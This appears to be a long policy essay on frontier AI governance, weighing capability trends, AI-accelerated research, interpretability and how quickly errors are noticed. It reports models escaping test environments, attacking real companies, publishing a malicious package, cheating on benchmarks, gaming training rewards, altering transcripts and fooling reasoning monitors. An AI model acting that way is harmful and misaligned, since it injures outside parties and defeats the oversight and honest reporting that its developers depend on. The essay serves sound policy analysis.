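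| Position | Change expected in the world | Change wanted in policy |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large over decades, modest over a few years | Mostly within normal policymaking |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Possibly a century of progress in a decade | Early preparation on many fronts |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction if anyone builds superintelligence | A global halt |
| EU code of practice | No forecast needed | Tests, limits and safeguards for the most capable models |

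People who place AI governance in the crisis quadrant are often thinking of the second column, while those who place it in incremental politics tend to be thinking of the third, so their answers are compatible. Patel's forecast describes events, so someone could believe all of it without knowing whether to favour a treaty, a licensing law or more money for cyber defence.

Separating the two measures settles only part of the dispute, because each side's policy also depends on what it expects to happen. Kapoor and Narayanan can recommend strengthening the ordinary policy process because they expect it to have enough time to work. They admit that the process is in poor condition in the United States, where many officials and groups can block a measure and procedures have multiplied. If the change took three years instead of thirty, a process that needed five would finish too late, however much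 better it was in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares would have little reason to propose so drastic a treaty if they thought people could correct a misaligned superintelligence after noticing the problem.

Small policy steps can also add up over time. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments trying to prevent the spread of AI would move from chip controls to licences and then to control over what researchers may publish. Each step might go only slightly further than the one before, but together they would greatly change the state's powers, through the method that Lindblom thought cautious. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

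### What the parties would have to settle

These differences rest on factual disputes that better definitions cannot resolve. One is about how gradual the change will be. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but expect the effects to take years to spread because products, habits and institutions change slowly. Patel and Kokotajlo think that AI which does AI research could shorten the whole process. The relevant evidence is how smoothly capabilities improve and whether harm depends on those slower changes, which an attacker can often bypass.

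The parties divide differently over understanding and feedback. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can already predict the outcome that matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor think research and experience will show whether the danger exists, and the European code relies on tests to show when a particular model has become dangerous. These positions depend on how much a good test result should raise confidence that a model is safe. Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or deceptive, meaning that it behaves well only under observation. If a test catches 30 percent of deceptive models and never fails a safe one, a pass raises the probability of safety only from 50 to about 59 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that better detection can solve, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to evade detection.

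The parties also disagree about tolerance for error. Resilience is a sensible policy for harms that leave a society able to repair its defences, as the early computer worms did, but it gives no second chance if the first failure ends human control. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how well future AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice. Someone who shared Patel's timeline could therefore still favour small steps if they thought mistakes with such systems were survivable, and someone who expected superintelligence only in 2060 could favour a halt before then if they thought even one mistake might not be.

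## Whether AI capabilities advance continuously

People who call AI progress continuous may mean that a broad index of capability rises smoothly, that performance on each particular task improves smoothly, or that the effects on society grow smoothly. One can hold without the others. For example, a broad index could rise steadily until capability passes a threshold and the effects on society change suddenly.

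The rival placements of frontier AI governance depend on different meanings of "continuous". Narayanan and Kapoor's placement requires AI's effects on society to be gradual, though they accept that AI methods may improve suddenly. The European code of practice depends on fairly predictable performance on particular dangerous tasks, because developers test at intervals and an ability could appear between tests. The crisis placement doesn't require a sudden jump, since a century of progress in a decade could follow a smooth curve. Yudkowsky and Soares could also accept that an index of AI capabilities rises smoothly, because they fear a sudden loss of people's ability to correct the system.

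### How the smooth curves are made

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models that took several of them, and gives each model the score that best fits its results. A mathematics index that Epoch built along similar lines shows the idea. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

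σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When aⱼ is 1, a model answers correctly about 5 percent of the time if its ability is 3 units below the question's difficulty, 50 percent if the two are equal, and 95 percent if its ability is 3 units above. So if ability rises steadily, the success rate on any one question stays near zero, then climbs quickly, then levels off.

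Epoch's scale has no natural unit. Globaia explains that Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and refits the whole index as new results arrive, so old scores can shift by a few points.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then the record score has risen along a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. Epoch's line gave about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent range from 164 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, according to Epoch's newsletter. That score is about five months ahead of the line but at the upper edge of the range, so on its own it is weak evidence of a break in the trend.

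Over a longer period the index looks less smooth. Before reasoning models, the record rose by only 6 points a year. At that pace, it would have reached about 144 in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162, a gap equal to almost three years of progress at the old rate. Even within each period, the record rose unevenly. GPT-4 held it for nearly a year from March 2023, whereas OpenAI's o1 beat the previous record by 6 points after three months.

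Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to early data and compared how well each predicted later data. On three of four measures, two separate lines predicted best, with a one-off jump where reasoning models begin and a slope two to three times steeper afterwards. On the fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single line predicted best. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results, so the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work.

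METR measures progress in human working time, a unit that is easier to picture. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled professionals about two hours, though the model usually finishes them several times faster.

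*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

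The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler re-ran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

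A steady doubling of time horizons can also hide uneven progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. If so, whether progress looks smooth depends partly on the choice of scale.

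Lewis's objection is a good reason not to treat the straightness of a line as a fact about nature, but it matters less for judging whether a particular ability arrived earlier than people had forecast. Careful readers have made wrong forecasts even from smooth curves. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, already above what the long-run trend implied. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too low.

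Measurement is failing for the longest tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's older suite take people 16 hours or more. Models also cheat, for example by extracting hidden code that contains the expected answer. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. A jump of that size between two models could reflect a real gain in capability or a change in how often they cheat.

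### Jumps on particular tasks

A time horizon is an average over tasks, many of which a model either always or never completes. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A regulator concerned with one task, such as breaking into a power company's network, can learn little from the average about whether the model would succeed at it always, sometimes or never.

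ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out the rules of unfamiliar environments, shows how quickly scores on one test can rise. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard test setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent, according to results collected by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Astra also scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, which shows what it can do with suitable tools, but the standard scores are a fairer measure of how much the models themselves improved.

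The S-shaped curve can produce such a rise without a sudden change in ability. Moving from 1 to 79 percent takes about 6 units of ability when aⱼ is 1. If models gained those units at a steady rate over the eight months, they would have scored about 16 percent halfway through. Checking whether the rate was steady would require scores from the months in between. For someone relying on the test as a warning, this may matter less than the timing, because even at a steady rate the score would rise from 16 to 79 percent in four months.

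Hacking ability is a clearer case of progress ahead of trend. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence that June, found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Seven months would make little difference to a government that revises its cyber defences every five years, but a government that had timed repairs to finish just before models reached that level would not have completed them.

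The count of solved problems in mathematics rose even more abruptly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were solved between 1992 and 2025, so the yearly rate rose to more than sixty times the average for that period. Because the count includes only complete proofs, it does not reflect steady improvement in reasoning until that improvement is enough to finish a proof. The count also depends on when companies choose to use their strongest models on famous problems.

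Sometimes a trend that looked steady breaks. From data up to April 2026, researchers forecast that the length of tasks models can do without writing out their reasoning would exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that this model can probably already do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks in the set, but most of the range is far above the forecast for 2028.

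An older dispute explains why people can disagree about whether the same results show a jump. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small language models and appeared in larger ones. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of a sum right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 90 to 99 percent, its chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1 to 35 to 90 percent. Scoring with partial credit would show steady improvement, but someone who needs the correct sum would still see a jump, as would someone defending against an attack that works only when every step succeeds. Regulators can take a practical suggestion from the critics and track the separate steps.

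### Whether AI research by AI will bend the curve

A capability index could depart from its trend if AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors. Runaway growth would require each gain in capability to make the next one come faster. A permanent speed-up, such as from 14 points a year to 28, would only produce a steeper straight line.

The early part of such a curve would be easy to miss. Suppose every 14 points gained makes research 10 percent faster, and discoveries do not become harder. With x measured in years of progress at the old pace, the rate is

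dx/dt = 1.1^x

After three years, the index would have gained about 3.5 years' worth of progress and would be 7 or 8 points above the old line. Claude Fable 5.2's lead in November was about 6 points. After ten years, the index would have gained 32 years' worth. If discoveries became harder to make at a matching rate, the added difficulty would cancel the effect and the line would stay straight. The numbers are invented, but they show why neither side should expect a few points above or below trend to settle the question.

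METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed evidence for a speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

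Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The published points also permit a less dramatic reading. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a comment on LessWrong, replots them as a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump from building a larger model is not self-reinforcing, though the steeper slope might be.

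A small experiment avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's final performance after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

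How much that matters depends on the rest of the work. If AI makes a share f of research s times faster and the remaining tasks take as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes half of research 1.8 times as fast (f = 0.5, s = 1.8), research as a whole goes about 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI finished its half instantly, the overall speed could only double. The part that AI does badly therefore limits the gain, and METR's tests suggest that this part includes designing new AI evaluations. When METR asked models to design some, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR (2026) likewise considered the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on checkable tasks but unlikely to fully automate AI research.

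Google DeepMind offers the best evidence on the other side. In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, it reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, one of its leaders said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

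Both statements can be true. AI might be producing a growing share of DeepMind's gains while other sources of progress decline, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Or the situation may have changed within weeks, since the interview concerned recent gains. The October report deserves more weight on the question of pace because it describes a measured rate, while the interview contains an opinion about causes. But DeepMind chose and maintains the index, just as Anthropic chose what METR could publish.

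*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the benchmark curves using the companies' own records. Extending METR's trend using the Epoch index gives a horizon of nearly 27 hours at 80 percent reliability for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from its internal work, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which is about 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam matches comparable models. The benchmark figures are extrapolated, and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Growth matters more than the gap in levels for the question of continuity, and OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extended trend implied.

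At Anthropic, at least, AI is already speeding up research whose results can be checked. The evidence does not yet show that this speedup reinforces itself, and DeepMind's steady index suggests that heavy use of AI for coding is not enough to make it do so.

### Smooth inputs and abrupt effects

The effects of AI capabilities could jump even if the capabilities themselves never did. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, treat AI and its surroundings as a complex system, whose many interacting parts make the whole hard to predict. They note that the computation used in training grew four- or fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, and that the main measure of training error falls predictably as such inputs grow. But the particular abilities that result are much less predictable. The paper compares their appearance to water freezing as it cools.

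Interconnection can then enlarge a small failure. Many companies build products on the same few models, so a flaw in one model can appear in all of them at once, and Kolt and colleagues give the example of a power cut that disables the internet and so causes further power cuts. Suppose each failure causes r others on average. The expected total, counting the original, is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

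for r below 1. At r = 0.5 a single failure becomes 2, at 0.9 it becomes 10 and at 0.99 it becomes 100. Once r reaches 1, only the size of the network limits the average. A company that connects AI agents to a few more systems each month raises r gradually and may see little difference until late.

Costs can cross a threshold in the same way. If breaking into a small firm earns a criminal $500 but costs $600, it isn't worth doing. If cheaper AI lowers the cost to $450, thousands of similar firms become worth attacking within the same few months. Defenders may have crossed a similar threshold in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos.

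Kolt and colleagues conclude that governments need the capacity to act early and on a large scale, and to adjust as they learn. They add that the case for forceful measures can weaken with time, as it does for border closures once an epidemic has spread. Their comparisons show that abrupt effects are possible but not how often to expect them, and many effects lag behind capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. An office that waits for AI to meet that standard will change slowly, but attackers don't need to wait because they can profit from a tool that fails most of the time.

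Officials can also fall behind when capabilities advance smoothly. If the length of checkable tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months and officials learn of an effect a year late, that length will have grown by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10. By the time they responded to models that could do a week's work, current models would be doing tasks of about ten weeks. Task length does not directly measure harm. But a smooth capability curve does not guarantee the kind of continuity that small steps require, because last year's experience would concern much weaker systems.

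### Evidence that could settle it

The index should soon show whether progress made a one-time jump or has lastingly sped up. The trend since 2024 implies a record of about 182 in November 2027. If progress continues at the usual 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, the record will be about 188, and the lead of 2026 will look like a one-off. If the pace has doubled, the record will be above 200. If several developers scored near 200 without a matching rise in computation, that would be strong evidence that AI research by AI had changed the trend. If only Anthropic did, the cause could be specific to that company.

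METR could test whether the process reinforces itself by repeating its randomised experiment with each new generation of models, on open-ended research as well as on scripts with a measurable running time. Developers would also have to publish how much computation and staff they added, so that others could separate the effect of these additions from AI's contribution. Outside reviewers with access to a developer's information may still disagree with the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

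For dangerous tasks, the useful evidence is a record of forecasts made before the tests. A developer could use smaller or partly trained models to predict how well the finished model will perform each step of a cyberattack, publish the prediction and then report the score. If such forecasts usually held, they would firmly support limits tied to capabilities, even where scores rose steeply. Repeated surprises would undermine those limits, even if the general index rose in a straight line.

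Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends most on evidence about when harm occurs, which is also the hardest evidence to collect. Counts of break-ins, fraud losses and software flaws, gathered in the same way for months before and after each major release, could show whether harm rises as soon as capabilities improve or only after organisations adopt the new systems. But companies often conceal break-ins, and a large enough rise in reporting could look like a rise in crime.

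## Whether frontier AI is understood and feedback arrives in time

Counts of break-ins and fraud are most useful to people who cannot predict the danger. A doctor treating high blood pressure can't predict exactly how a patient will respond to a drug, so she prescribes a low dose, measures the pressure two weeks later and adjusts the dose. In incremental politics, officials likewise rely on feedback in place of understanding. Poor understanding of frontier AI is therefore not a reason to reject small steps if errors come to light quickly. If they don't, officials lack both the knowledge required for the synoptic method and the timely corrections required for disjointed incrementalism.

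Feedback can't replace understanding completely, since the doctor still has to know what a reading means and how long the drug takes to work.

### What researchers can explain inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it, so their progress is a fairly direct measure of how well anyone understands these systems. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team needed to explain why models had misbehaved, and it worried that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning would catch fewer problems in future.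 A year earlier, Smith had described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

A full account has also proved difficult, as Lindsey acknowledges, partly because networks represent more concepts than they have numbers to hold them. A network with two numbers for three concepts, for example, can give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. The overlap between any two directions is cos 120° = −0.5, so switching one concept fully on also registers as minus one half of each of the others. Because of this overlap, a researcher reading the numbers might find a link between contracts and chess that serves no purpose. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied such links in a network with one layer, whereas frontier models have many. The links can mislead researchers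 even when they have identified every concept correctly.

Translating a model's internal state into words has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One copy turns a snapshot of the internal state, a long list of numbers, into text. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. Closer reconstructions earn a higher reward, so the texts come to carry more information about the original state. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method revealed that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without writing this down. The training does not explicitly reward texts for being faithful, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on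 such tools in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and holds as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Part of the evidence comes from an old image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the same holds for frontier models, the outlook is much better than most of the field assumed. Even so, knowing what each neuron responds to is some way from predicting what a model will do over thirty hours of work, just as someone who knows what every employee of a bank does may fail to foresee a run on it.

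Researchers have also relied on a simpler source of information, the reasoning that models write out as they work, but this source is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A new model can therefore make an established method less informative, so understanding does not always build up from one model to the next.

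Experiments can establish what causes a model's behavior without anyone interpreting its neurons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 flawed exercises that allowed it to earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model dangerously persistent. Trial and error requires this kind of partial theory, though it is far less complete than an aircraft designer's knowledge of a valve.

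### How far apart the forecasters are

Expert forecasts also suggest low understanding, because they differ more than engineers' forecasts of next year's traffic on a bridge probably would. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In November, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, ten years after Patel's date for AI that matches the best experts.

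These forecasts concern different milestones, and the institute's panel answered before most of the year's results in mathematics, so some of the gap may not reflect real disagreement. But Erdil's own forecast is very wide, with a median of 2040 and a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, so choosing which expert to trust would not give a government a date to plan around. The closeness of 2047 and 2050 does not amount to a consensus either, since a median does not show how much the members of each group disagree.

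### Errors that nobody noticed

With so little agreement beforehand, much depends on correcting errors after they occur. Someone has to notice the error, tell the people who can act, work out what it means and respond before the next model arrives. If each of these four steps succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 41 percent of errors would be corrected in time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

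Anthropic's disclosures between July and September 2026 document the whole chain. All the incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular.

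Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

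The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic only started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic found all three incidents by the next day. The first two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. The repository's security systems had removed the malicious package after about an hour, so some feedback came almost immediately, but nobody traced the package to an AI model in a test.

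Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Six of the 141,006 runs it searched in July were involved in the three incidents. A random 1 percent sample would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶), and a 10 percent sample about a 47 percent chance. Sampling is therefore likely to miss rare faults, even when they matter more than the common ones it detects.

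Anthropic's July search also missed a case. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic found the case in August while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January incident happened in testing, with safeguards off, so it does not contradict METR's statement, and METR might have reached the same verdict had it known. But it suggests that a lack of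 known incidents can be weak evidence of safety.

Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 50 percent chance of causing an incident within two months. If people would notice 90 percent of incidents, two months without a noticed incident raise the probability that the model is safe from 50 to about 65 percent. If they would notice only 10 percent, the probability rises to 51 percent.

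Monitoring can shorten the delay if it is running. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but the monitor was not running on those tests. Anthropic had a similar gap, since its monitoring covered internal coding agents better than evaluations, especially those run by other companies. Both companies had treated tests as if they could not have real-world effects.

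### How the first reading changed

Disclosure was fast once the search began. On 27 July Anthropic told the affected organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it told the public. It did so voluntarily, and its search had depended on OpenAI's earlier decision to publish. In September it promised regular reports on model behaviour, and its *Alignment* page lists one, dated 9 October, on unintended actions. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety. Benton also thinks it "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic had no incident as severe as OpenAI's.

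In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to think that everything was a simulation. It was cautiously optimistic because the most recent model had stopped on its own. About six weeks later, in September, Anthropic withdrew much of this, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they had written.

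Resampling did much to change the assessment. Researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the transcript, alter the evidence it sees and check whether its actions change. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, stronger evidence that its environment was real should have stopped it. That evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the researchers supplied unambiguous proof. The internal research model continued its attack in most of the resampled runs, so the behaviour that had looked reassuring in July may have been luck.

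Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task. A company that had relied only on the July interpretation could have sealed its test environments without addressing the models' behaviour.

Outsiders still read the events differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner built all four environments. Both explanations can be true. Properly isolated environments would probably have prevented the incidents, as Anthropic believes, but they would not have changed how the models behave when isolation fails.

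Investigators can also lack the evidence they need. Henry recounts that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face breach. They had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved. METR found that the agents had made small alterations to about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out that it had missed better attempts.

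Monitors can also adopt a model's faulty interpretation. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because it too accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. METR had raised a similar concern in its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, warning that conclusions about the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident.

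### Acting before the next model

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began its review. By the end of August it had built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It had also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and paused some training exercises for several weeks. Its outside partners now have to check that an environment is sealed before each evaluation, and to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as factual claims that may be false.

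The behaviour itself was harder to correct. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30 percent of the time. That is a large improvement in one generation, but Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning. It also doubts how well simulation results apply to the real world. Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in its audits before release, partly because no earlier exercise had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

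Other episodes show a company correcting itself more quickly. In February, after seeing signs that a model in training was gaming its rewards, Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the exercises for repair. But its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed exercises stayed in use. By then the company was producing new exercises faster than it could vet them.

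### Models that stay inside the company

All these corrections happened within one company, and governments learned of the incidents when it chose to tell them. The gap between what companies know and what the public knows may widen if companies keep their strongest models for themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said unreleased models were far more powerful than public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

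The sources were unnamed, and outsiders cannot check what they said about particular models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

When a company uses a model only internally, it can watch a few thousand employees much more closely than a billion customers, so it may notice errors sooner. But the public loses most of its sources of information, because hospitals, independent researchers and ordinary users never see the model. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to learn about AI as organisations try it on minor tasks first. A model that only its developer uses skips that stage but can still affect the world, as happened in the Hugging Face breach.

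### Examiners who are there by invitation

Outside assessors could supply some of the missing information. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

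OpenAI followed in November, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements address a weakness, since an assessor with wide access can ask for transcripts that a company did not think to search. They are still weaker than banking supervision, because an AI company could end or narrow its agreements, whereas a bank examiner has legal powers and does not need the bank's consent to stay. Redactions, even narrow ones, also meant that readers of METR's October assessment of Anthropic had to trust much of METR's judgement instead of checking it.

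A delay in publication does more harm in frontier AI than in most fields. If an assessor finds a fault in June and publishes in October, the company can correct it in the meantime, but a rival whose model has the same fault may release it without knowing. Anthropic began its own search because OpenAI had not delayed publication.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Because feedback is slow and partial, governments face what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". The second edition, published in February 2026 by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks appears slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to harm.

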